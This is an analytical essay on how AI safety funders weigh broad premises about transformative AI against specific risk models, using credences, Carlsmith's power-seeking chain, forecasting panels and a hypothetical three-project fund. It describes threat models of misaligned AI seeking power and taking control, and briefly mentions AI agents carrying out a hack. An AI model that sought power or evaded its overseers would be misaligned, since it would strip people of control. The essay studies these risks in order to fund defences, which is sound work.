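# Dividing research effort between broad premises about transformative AI and specific models of its risks

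## The decision and the assumptions behind it

Much of the influential research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence depends on philanthropic grants, and the people who award them rely on assumptions that nobody can yet check. Some are very broad, such as the assumptions that AI will change the world enormously and that what people do now can affect how that goes. Others are narrow, such as the idea that AI systems with the wrong goals will take control from their makers, or that mathematicians are the right people to prevent it. A person can be nearly sure of the broad assumptions and doubt every narrow one. Someone else may think that very powerful AI would almost certainly try to take control, but doubt that anyone will build it in time to matter. Confidence in the broad assumptions bears on how much money goes to AI work, while confidence in the narrow ones bears on which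 dangers to address, what to investigate first, and whom to hire.

### Who decides, and what they can vary

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The largest funder today is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 piece *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

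*$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures have together committed $4.5 billion to global health programmes over three years. A funder of this size therefore has a real choice about how to split its money between AI and everything else. Within AI, it can vary the size of its grants, how fast it makes them, and whether it waits for proposals or looks for founders. It can also plan for different arrival dates for transformative AI. Coefficient Giving has one team working out what to do if it arrives within the next few years, and other teams, organised by theme, that hedge across a range of dates.

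Staff time is often scarcer than money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. Most of them do little explicit arithmetic. 80,000 Hours describes a mixture of personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the record of similar grants. These decisions still rest on assumptions, which are harder to challenge when nobody writes them down.

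A small donor with a few thousand dollars has fewer choices: how much of it goes to AI, and whether to pick the recipients or give to a fund. EA Funds, which launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026, argues for giving to a fund because lone donors mostly hear about organisations that are already visible, which tend to be the ones that least need more money. EA Funds was raising money when it made this argument, though it grants that some well-connected donors may do better by themselves. Its new fund mainly makes grants below $150,000 to early-stage projects in technical safety and governance. A donor who gives through it accepts its judgement about which dangers matter, and controls little beyond the amount and the choice of fund.

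A research group makes this choice when it sets its agenda. Resolution, a nonprofit that a group of alignment researchers announced in June 2026, aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Resolution plans several research divisions, each under a director with considerable autonomy, and describes its lines of research as bets that could all fail. The final list of divisions depends on which directors join, so hiring settles part of the agenda. This makes a research group slower to change direction than a funder, which can make different grants the next year. A group that has hired a dozen learning theorists will probably keep working on learning theory for some time.

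### Four links in a chain

Anyone who pays for research into one particular danger from AI is betting on four things at once:

1. Transformative AI arrives within the period that matters.
2. Work done now can affect how it goes.
3. A given mechanism causes the harm.
4. Given skills reduce that harm.

**Transformative AI** means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the more detailed version given there, AI qualifies if it can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, without human help and for roughly what it costs to employ people. It also qualifies if it can do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then remakes society, or if an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or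 autonomous weapons is the main cause of the change. A system that sped up science enough would count even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities, so the term is looser than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can) or "superintelligence" (one that far exceeds people in virtually every domain).

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually refers to a much more modest change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being, which changed much more after the original industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise notes that the business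 effects consultants call transformative fall far short of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. As a result, two people can give the same probability for "transformative AI" and disagree completely about what is coming.

The **broad premise** combines the first two links, that transformative AI will arrive within the period that matters and that work done now can affect how it goes. A call for proposals that Coefficient Giving opened in 2026 relies on very little beyond this premise. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it offers $10–30 million for work to ensure that advances in AI improve health and well-being, particularly in poorer countries. A funder could support that work without believing any account in which AI causes a catastrophe.

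The first half of the premise can be true without the second. As Garfinkel (2018) pointed out in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a technology can matter enormously without giving anyone early on much leverage over how it turns out. The same evidence can even support one half and weaken the other. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), which announces a group working on the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, offers the opinion that most AI safety work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. On that view, news that progress is faster than expected strengthens the first half and weakens the second. It is then unclear whether the news makes the broad premise as a whole more likely, at least for slow kinds of research.

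A **risk model**, also called a "threat model" or "risk scenario", is a specific account of how AI would cause serious harm. In one well-known example, AI systems seek power to achieve goals their designers never intended, until nearly everyone has permanently lost control of the future. *Threat Model Literature Review*, from DeepMind's safety team, sets out that account as a series of claims, each conditional on the earlier ones. The review counts this format as a strength because it helps people estimate probabilities and find the exact step where they disagree. It also lists as a weakness that the account leaves out how anyone came to build such systems.

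In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah calls the missing part a threat model and divides it in two. The "development model" covers how people get to powerful AI, and the "risk model", in a narrower sense, covers how that AI leads to existential catastrophe. A funder who pays for work on a danger is betting on both parts, so one term can cover them when the question is how to divide a budget. In *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance*, Clarke (2021) distinguishes specific arguments for AI work from general ones by how much of this detail they include.

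A **skill assumption** is an assumption about which kind of expertise will reduce a given risk. Resolution makes an unusually explicit one. According to Reed's summary of an August 2026 interview with its leader, Geoffrey Irving, the organisation plans to combine mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with heavy use of AI to automate the research, because it thinks AI companies have neglected theory in favour of empirical tinkering. Coefficient Giving has funded a similar idea, with an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Someone could accept the whole power-seeking story above and still think these are the wrong people to hire. They might expect the engineers who train the largest models to solve the problem by trial and error, or think the useful skill is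 persuading governments to slow AI development.

### Putting numbers on the links

A **credence** is the probability a person assigns to a claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, someone who is 80% confident that a claim is true has a credence of 0.8 in it. Betting gives the number a more concrete meaning. A person with that credence should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The link is only approximate, since people who hate gambling may refuse the ticket at any price.

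In 2016, for example, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Karnofsky was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also yield a probability of at least 10%, but highly confident only that it would yield at least 1%.

A **conditional credence** is the probability assigned to one claim on the supposition that another is true. For example, someone might assign 0.3 to misaligned AI trying to seize control, supposing that transformative AI arrives. This corresponds to paying $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if misaligned AI tries to seize control, with a refund if transformative AI never arrives. Because of the refund, the chance that transformative AI arrives doesn't affect the ticket's fair price, so a person can hold this credence while thinking transformative AI very unlikely.

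The probability that all four links of the chain hold is the credence in the first multiplied by the conditional credence in each later link, given that the earlier ones are true. When exactly one of several rival possibilities is true, the credences in them must sum to 1. Suppose someone instead gives 0.3 to one risk model, 0.1 to a second and 0.7 to "neither". They would consider $30, $10 and $70 fair prices for three tickets that each pay $100 if the corresponding possibility is true. Buying all three would cost $110, but only one would pay out, so they would be certain to lose $10.

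### A fund with three projects

Imagine a fund with $10 million a year to spend on three possible projects. All the figures are invented to show the reasoning. Payoffs are in arbitrary units of good done for the same amount of money, so a payoff of 100 is ten times as good as one of 10.

Project A studies misaligned AI taking control. It pays 100 if transformative AI arrives and that risk model is right, and otherwise nothing.

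Project B defends against AI-assisted cyberattacks and has a payoff of 10 in every case, because such attacks are a danger even without transformative AI. Coefficient Giving mentions an independent investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Research of this general kind already attracts funding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant, and one of its suggested questions is whether training can improve a model's defensive cyber skills while barely improving its offensive ones.

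Project C studies AI-enabled seizure of power, in which a small group of people uses AI to take over one or more countries. The AI may do exactly what its operators ask, so solving A's problem would not necessarily help. Like A, Project C yields 100 if transformative AI arrives and the project's own risk model is right.

Supposing that transformative AI arrives, the fund has a credence of 0.3 that A's risk model is correct, 0.1 that C's is, and 0.6 that neither is. Its credence in the broad premise is a variable, *p*. There are therefore four possible states of the world.

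| State of the world | Credence | Project A pays | Project B pays | Project C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The broad premise is false | 1 − *p* | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The broad premise is true and A's risk model is right | 0.3*p* | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| The broad premise is true and C's risk model is right | 0.1*p* | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| The broad premise is true and neither model is right | 0.6*p* | 0 | 10 | 0 |

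If *p* is 0.5, for instance, the credences in the four rows are 0.5, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.3.

The table simplifies in several ways. It combines the first two links of the chain, so that work done now could affect transformative AI whenever it arrives. It relies on the skill assumption and on each project having hired the right people. It also excludes a world in which both A's and C's models are right, though an AI takeover attempt and a human one could happen in the same decade.

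The 0.6 for "neither" is not the probability that things go well, because it also covers dangers that the fund has not thought of or has no project for. One example is a gradual loss of human influence in which no person or machine seizes power. If the fund discovered such a danger, it might want a fourth project.

Not everyone who spends heavily on AI safety treats *p* as 1. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them passed on an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Such a crash could delay transformative AI beyond the period a funder cares about, though it would not show that the broad premise is false. In the table, news like that moves credence from the lower three rows to the top one.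 As long as the news has no bearing on what would happen if transformative AI did arrive, A's risk model stays three times as likely as C's.

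## Writing out the assumptions and finding the least certain one

The fund's credence in A's risk model is 0.3*p*, which can't exceed *p*, its credence in the broad premise. By the **conjunction rule**, a claim can't be more probable than another claim it presupposes. The probability of the narrower claim equals the probability of the broader one multiplied by a conditional probability, which is at most 1. Someone who gives 0.5 to transformative AI can't consistently give 0.6 to a takeover that only transformative AI could carry out.

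People often break this rule. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that for some pairs of events, in at least 80% of judgements, people rated both events happening together as likelier than one of them happening, though for other pairs the mistake is very rare. This mistake seems likely in a grant proposal that tells a vivid, detailed story about how AI goes wrong.

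A takeover can't be more probable than the arrival of transformative AI, but it can be more probable than the broad premise, which also requires that present work matters. This is because AI could take control even if nobody's work made any difference. Suppose a pessimist gives 0.8 to transformative AI arriving and 0.5 to present work mattering if it does, which gives the broad premise a probability of 0.4. If the pessimist also gives 0.7 to a takeover if transformative AI arrives, the probability of a takeover is 0.56, which is consistent even though it is higher than 0.4. But Project A helps only if the takeover model is right and present work can still matter, and the probability of both can't be above 0.4.

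### What "more certain" can mean

Someone who claims to be surer of a risk model than of transformative AI may have broken the rule, or may mean one of four reasonable things, each with different consequences for a budget.

They may be talking about a conditional credence. Imagine one funder who gives 0.2 to the broad premise and 0.9 to A's risk model if the premise is true, and another who gives 0.9 and 0.2. Both give 0.18 to the premise and the risk model both being true, which is the case where Project A is useful, so they agree about how A compares with Project B's cyber-defence work. But the funder who doubts the premise has only 0.02 left for all other outcomes of transformative AI, and so has little reason to look at Project C. The funder who doubts the risk model has 0.72 left for them, and should be curious about other dangers, including ones that nobody has described yet.

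The danger may instead be independent of transformative AI. A funder can assign a probability of 0.95 to serious AI-assisted cyberattacks and 0.5 to transformative AI, since neither presupposes the other. Cutting Project B because transformative AI looked further away would therefore be a mistake. Many dangers depend on transformative AI only partly. Suppose the chance that a small group uses AI to seize a country is 0.1 with transformative AI and 0.02 without it. For a funder who gives transformative AI a probability of only 0.2, the total is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.036, and nearly half of that comes from the case without transformative AI. The fund's table sets this part to zero for Project C, which matters little when *p* is high but could undervalue C when *p* is low.

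A third possibility is that the risk model has better evidence behind it, so new evidence would change the credence in it less. Say a funder gives 0.6 to the broad premise, but expects a year's news to move that to either 0.3 or 0.9, with equal probability. Its conditional credence in a risk model is 0.3, and the same year would move that only to 0.28 or 0.32. The premise has the higher credence, but is much less settled. That gives the funder a reason to investigate the premise first and to avoid long commitments that rely on it, but no reason to treat the 0.6 as lower, because the two possible future credences average 0.6.

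Credences about timing do move like this. As 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts, expectations of near-term AGI spread in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and receded in the second half of 2025. By early 2026, many experts were predicting that AI was about to start improving itself very rapidly. According to the article, AI became steadily more useful throughout, so changes in mood probably explain some of the movement.

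Finally, people may understand a mechanism well without thinking it likely. Suppose a funder assigns a probability of 0.05 to a danger that researchers can describe step by step, and 0.2 to a vaguer one, such as a gradual loss of human influence. If a project on the well-understood danger has a 0.4 chance of helping, and a project on the vague one has a 0.05 chance, the chance that the danger is real and the project helps is 0.02 for the first and 0.01 for the second. If preventing either danger would do equal good, the project on the less likely danger is the better use of money. Understanding the mechanism has raised the funder's credence in the skill assumption, that the project would help, but it should not change the funder's credence in the danger itself.

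### A chain that other people can check

A funder can tell these cases apart more easily after writing the assumptions down. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith divided the argument that such systems are dangerous into six premises about the period up to 2070, and gave each a credence conditional on all the earlier ones. The last column below, calculated from Carlsmith's figures, gives the overall probability if one premise were certain and the other credences stayed the same.

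| Premise | Carlsmith's credence | Overall probability if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
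| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The product of the six credences is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting the figure above 10%.

This chain has the virtue of being easy to criticise. It has a deadline and a rough measure of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas), and Carlsmith explains why each premise might be false. The 20% chance that premise 2 is false, for example, comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems do most of the work, so that planning and strategic awareness are not very useful. A reader who finds that implausible can change one number and keep the rest. Carlsmith admits that the premises are still too vague for a prediction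 market.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) builds on Carlsmith's written-out premises by mapping them onto closely related claims and reviewing the evidence for some of them. One of these claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test existing models for this knowledge, which they can't do for existential risk as a whole.

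Writing out the chain also shows that "the risk model is right" is ambiguous. If premise 1 is true, Carlsmith's figures imply a 21% chance that the chain reaches a trillion dollars of damage and an 8% chance that it reaches existential catastrophe. A funder needs to decide which of these its project is meant to prevent. It also needs to add links about what anyone could do about the danger, a question Carlsmith set aside.

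The least certain premise isn't necessarily the one with the lowest probability. Premises 3 and 5 are both at 40%, but Carlsmith describes particular trouble with premise 3, because it compares the difficulty of building two kinds of system that nobody has built. Carlsmith gives premise 6 95% but admits to not having thought about it very much. To see which premise's uncertainty matters most, one can write down the lowest and highest figures one could defend for each premise, then recalculate the overall probability with the others fixed. If premise 3 could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, the overall probability ranges from 2.6% to 9%. Moving premise 6 between 80% and 99% changes it only from 4.3% to 5.4%, so more thought about premise 6 would hardly help. When Carlsmith used low and high figures for all the premises at once, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

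### How multiplication misleads

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of 2%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, pointed out that once Trump had passed four stages, this reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later stages should get higher probabilities. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this raise those probabilities too little, because imagining a surprising result changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

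Yudkowsky also thinks people tend to choose middling probabilities, in which case the result depends largely on the number of steps. Six steps at 50% give 1.6%, and ten give 0.1%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, since Carlsmith already knew the earlier answer, but any funder can do the same check with little effort.

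It is less clear whether the method does badly in general. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he wanted to see more examples of the method's successes and failures before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, since Trump's nomination is only one case and Yudkowsky picked it after most of the results were in.

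A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith mentions that someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. The 5% is therefore a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks 5% is much too low. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Carlsmith's argument requires all six conditions to hold, while Soares thinks any one of several conditions could cause the catastrophe.

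*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing alternatives can inflate a probability, just as listing steps can shrink one. If ten independent routes to disaster are each given a 10% probability, the probability of at least one occurring is about 65%. If the right figure for each was 2%, the total should have been about 18%. A funder who distrusts long chains of steps should be just as wary of long lists of routes to disaster.

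### A forecast of 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, applied the method to the arrival of transformative AI. They multiplied about ten conditional probabilities, including 60% for the necessary algorithms, 40% for a way to train AI faster than people learn, 16% for running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker, and 46% for a large enough expansion of chip and electricity production. None of the probabilities was below 16%, but their product was 0.4%. A funder that accepted 0.4% as its credence in transformative AI would give almost nothing to Project A.

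Commenters objected that cheap AI and mass production of chips tend to come together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this, and that their figure for chip production would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed the earlier steps. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but it is harder to tell whether they adjusted their estimates enough. For example, they started from a historical rate of about 0.5% a year for the risk that an economic depression delays AI. One commenter doubted that this rate would still apply in a world where AI already did a fifth of today's work.

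Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that many of the steps weren't necessary. Suppose five random quantities each have an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. Similarly, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and more capable AI can work with worse robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they were multiplying conditional probabilities, and that they had considered a wide range of computing needs. The first answer doesn't address the objection, because conditioning on the previous step doesn't make an unnecessary step necessary. The second is better, but it covers only some of the trade-offs.

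There was a similar argument about war, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given a factor of about 70%. Christiano objected that a war would slow AI down without making it impossible. They explained that 70% was the probability that no war would delay AI beyond 2043, which is a sensible thing to estimate. Another commenter pointed out that a conflict over Taiwan might speed AI up, and put the chance of that at perhaps 20%. The forecast had steps for events that cause delay but none for events that save time, which probably biased it downwards.

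The order of the steps also matters. Christiano expected AI to automate research and development before it could do most physical jobs, and then speed up work on everything else, including robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't want to count on help from a machine that nobody could build until the chips existed. They allowed for help from weaker AI, but expected it to maintain the existing rate of acceleration rather than add much to it. This was probably the main disagreement, and they said so.

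Nobody can confirm their forecast before 2043, though the arrival of transformative AGI could refute it sooner, and opinion has moved a long way from it. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* said that even a median date of 2043 for AGI now feels rather late, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI that does nearly all human work at human cost or less, and said they would have given higher probabilities for a looser standard. A system that transformed science but couldn't teach children to swim would fail their test and could easily pass Karnofsky's. They also didn't treat 0.4% as a reason to ignore AI safety, which they called important, tractable and neglected.

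### When the structure or the whole argument is wrong

**Structural uncertainty** is doubt about which events belong in a model and how they connect. Changing the model's numbers doesn't remove it. In 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson added the possibility of AI improving itself to an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, and the median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043.

An essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest found an effect of this kind in Carlsmith's model. A chain of premises gives the probability that a catastrophe eventually happens, but ignores the chance that something else happens first. The essay turned the chain into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, an unrelated catastrophe, and a complete solution to alignment. It simulated the race thousands of times, using dates from a survey of people concerned about AI risk. The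 median respondent expected catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution slightly later, in 2060. But about a fifth of respondents put the solution first, and a model that uses only the medians ignores them. Letting the order vary reduced the risk from uncontrolled AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The exact figure deserves little weight. The model treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all danger, and some of the lost probability went to other disasters, such as nuclear war. The effect is also much weaker if catastrophe would come soon, because there is less time for anything else to happen first. Still, one assumption about the order of events changed the answer by as much as a serious disagreement about one of the premises would, and people who debate Carlsmith's percentages could easily overlook it.

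Nobody can list every such assumption, so it helps to allow for the chance that the whole argument is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for this:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the event, A is the claim that the argument is sound (not Project A), and the vertical bar means "supposing that". For example, a safety report might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the second half of the formula adds one in a million. The full estimate is then about a thousand times the report's.

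Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that the argument for the 0.4% forecast is flawed, and would put transformative AGI by 2043 at 20% without that argument. The reader's credence should be 0.004 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2.4%, six times the published figure. Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Moderate estimates change less. Suppose the argument behind the fund's *p* gives 0.5 but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the fund would fall back on 0.2 without it. Then *p* should be 0.44.

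Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws separately in the background theory, the model built on it, and the calculations. One of their examples is an argument of around 30 steps for the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. Even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of failing, far more than the risk being estimated. A chain like Carlsmith's involves very little arithmetic, so the theory and the model deserve the most scrutiny. Adding a second argument that relies on different assumptions helps more than making the first more precise, because both arguments would have to fail.

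Some forecasters already correct their own models in this way. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of them predicts fully automated coding about a year and a half later than the model does. The same forecaster predicts AI that surpasses top human experts a year and a half earlier than the model does, because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy.

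## Estimating confidence at each level

A fund that needs a figure for *p* can start from other people's forecasts, provided it knows exactly what question they answered. The most regular source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Each month the institute puts a new set of questions, or "wave", to AI scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. It also asks members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

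### The broad premise

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026) gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercial AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

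Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A fund therefore has to decide which period it is planning for before it can use the panel's estimates, since the chance over the next 40 years is about three times the chance over the next 13.

Another Wave 8 question measures expectations of transformative AI more directly than the AGI question does. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will be at level 10. Together that is a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The gap makes sense because AI can be transformative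 without meeting the panel's stricter definition of AGI.

The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but barely changed for the public. Some participants' answers changed much more. In nine months, 15% raised their expected level by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. A fund should therefore expect any figure it uses for the broad premise to keep changing.

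These forecasts also cover only the first half of the premise, that AGI will arrive. The fund has to judge whether work done now can affect the outcome. If it takes the panel's 40% for AGI by 2050 as the chance of arrival, and gives a 0.7 chance that present work matters if AGI arrives, then *p* is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

### Progress since the panel answered

Some of the panel's forecasts are already out of date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's **50% time horizon** is how long a skilled person would need for tasks on which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more reliably, so a measurement of one can't confirm or refute a forecast of the other.

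Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the 50% horizon for the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the best model in January had a horizon of about five hours, and that Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the guess already looked much too low. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is above Cotra's median but below 40 hours, which Cotra had given about a one in five chance. The comparison is inexact because METR had moved to new, harder tasks.

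The panel forecast the 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the public's median and close to the other two.

The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If it has doubled every 3.6 months since May, like the 50% horizon, it passed ten hours in November. If it has doubled every seven months, the older rate, it would be almost six hours, well above every median forecast for the end of the year. At either rate, 2030 now looks much too late a forecast for reaching eight hours.

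The time horizons are rough estimates, because METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the horizons themselves.

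Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found a different problem. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was. The objection is weaker for recent growth, which has happened well above that range.

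A more serious concern is that tasks with checkable answers may not resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

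Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Based on an estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Their date is 23 years before the panel's median date for AGI, but it concerns only AI research, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation.

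A fund that starts from the panel's 40% has good reason to raise it, because the short-range forecasts, the only ones anyone can check so far, were too low. How far to raise it depends on how well success at software carries over to other occupations, and Naam's figures are a reason for caution about that.

### Risk if the premise is true

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains, forecasters estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They did this for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These were the median expert's answers:

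| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

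The fund needs a credence in a danger supposing that transformative AI arrives, and the 10% is closer to that than the 2%. But the 10% still doesn't measure Project A's risk model, because it includes every way AI could kill at least a tenth of humanity and leaves out takeovers that kill fewer. The fund's credence in A's model is 0.3, three times as high. To defend it, the fund would have to argue either that most AI takeovers would kill less than a tenth of humanity or that the panel is too optimistic.

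For Project C, which concerns small groups seizing power, the nearest evidence comes from a question about authoritarianism. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. The panel expected little change overall when it did not assume rapid progress. The 25% forecast is weak support for C's mechanism, because a country can become authoritarian through elections and court appointments, with no AI-assisted coup.

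The evidence for Project B, the cyber-defence project, is more direct. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Experts expected losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Even the slow-progress forecast more than doubles the 2025 figure, which supports the fund's assumption that B is useful whatever happens. A more precise table might give B a somewhat higher payoff in the states where transformative AI arrives.

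### A danger more probable than AGI

Wave 9 also has a real example of people being surer of a danger than of the broad premise. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. The Wave 8 figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

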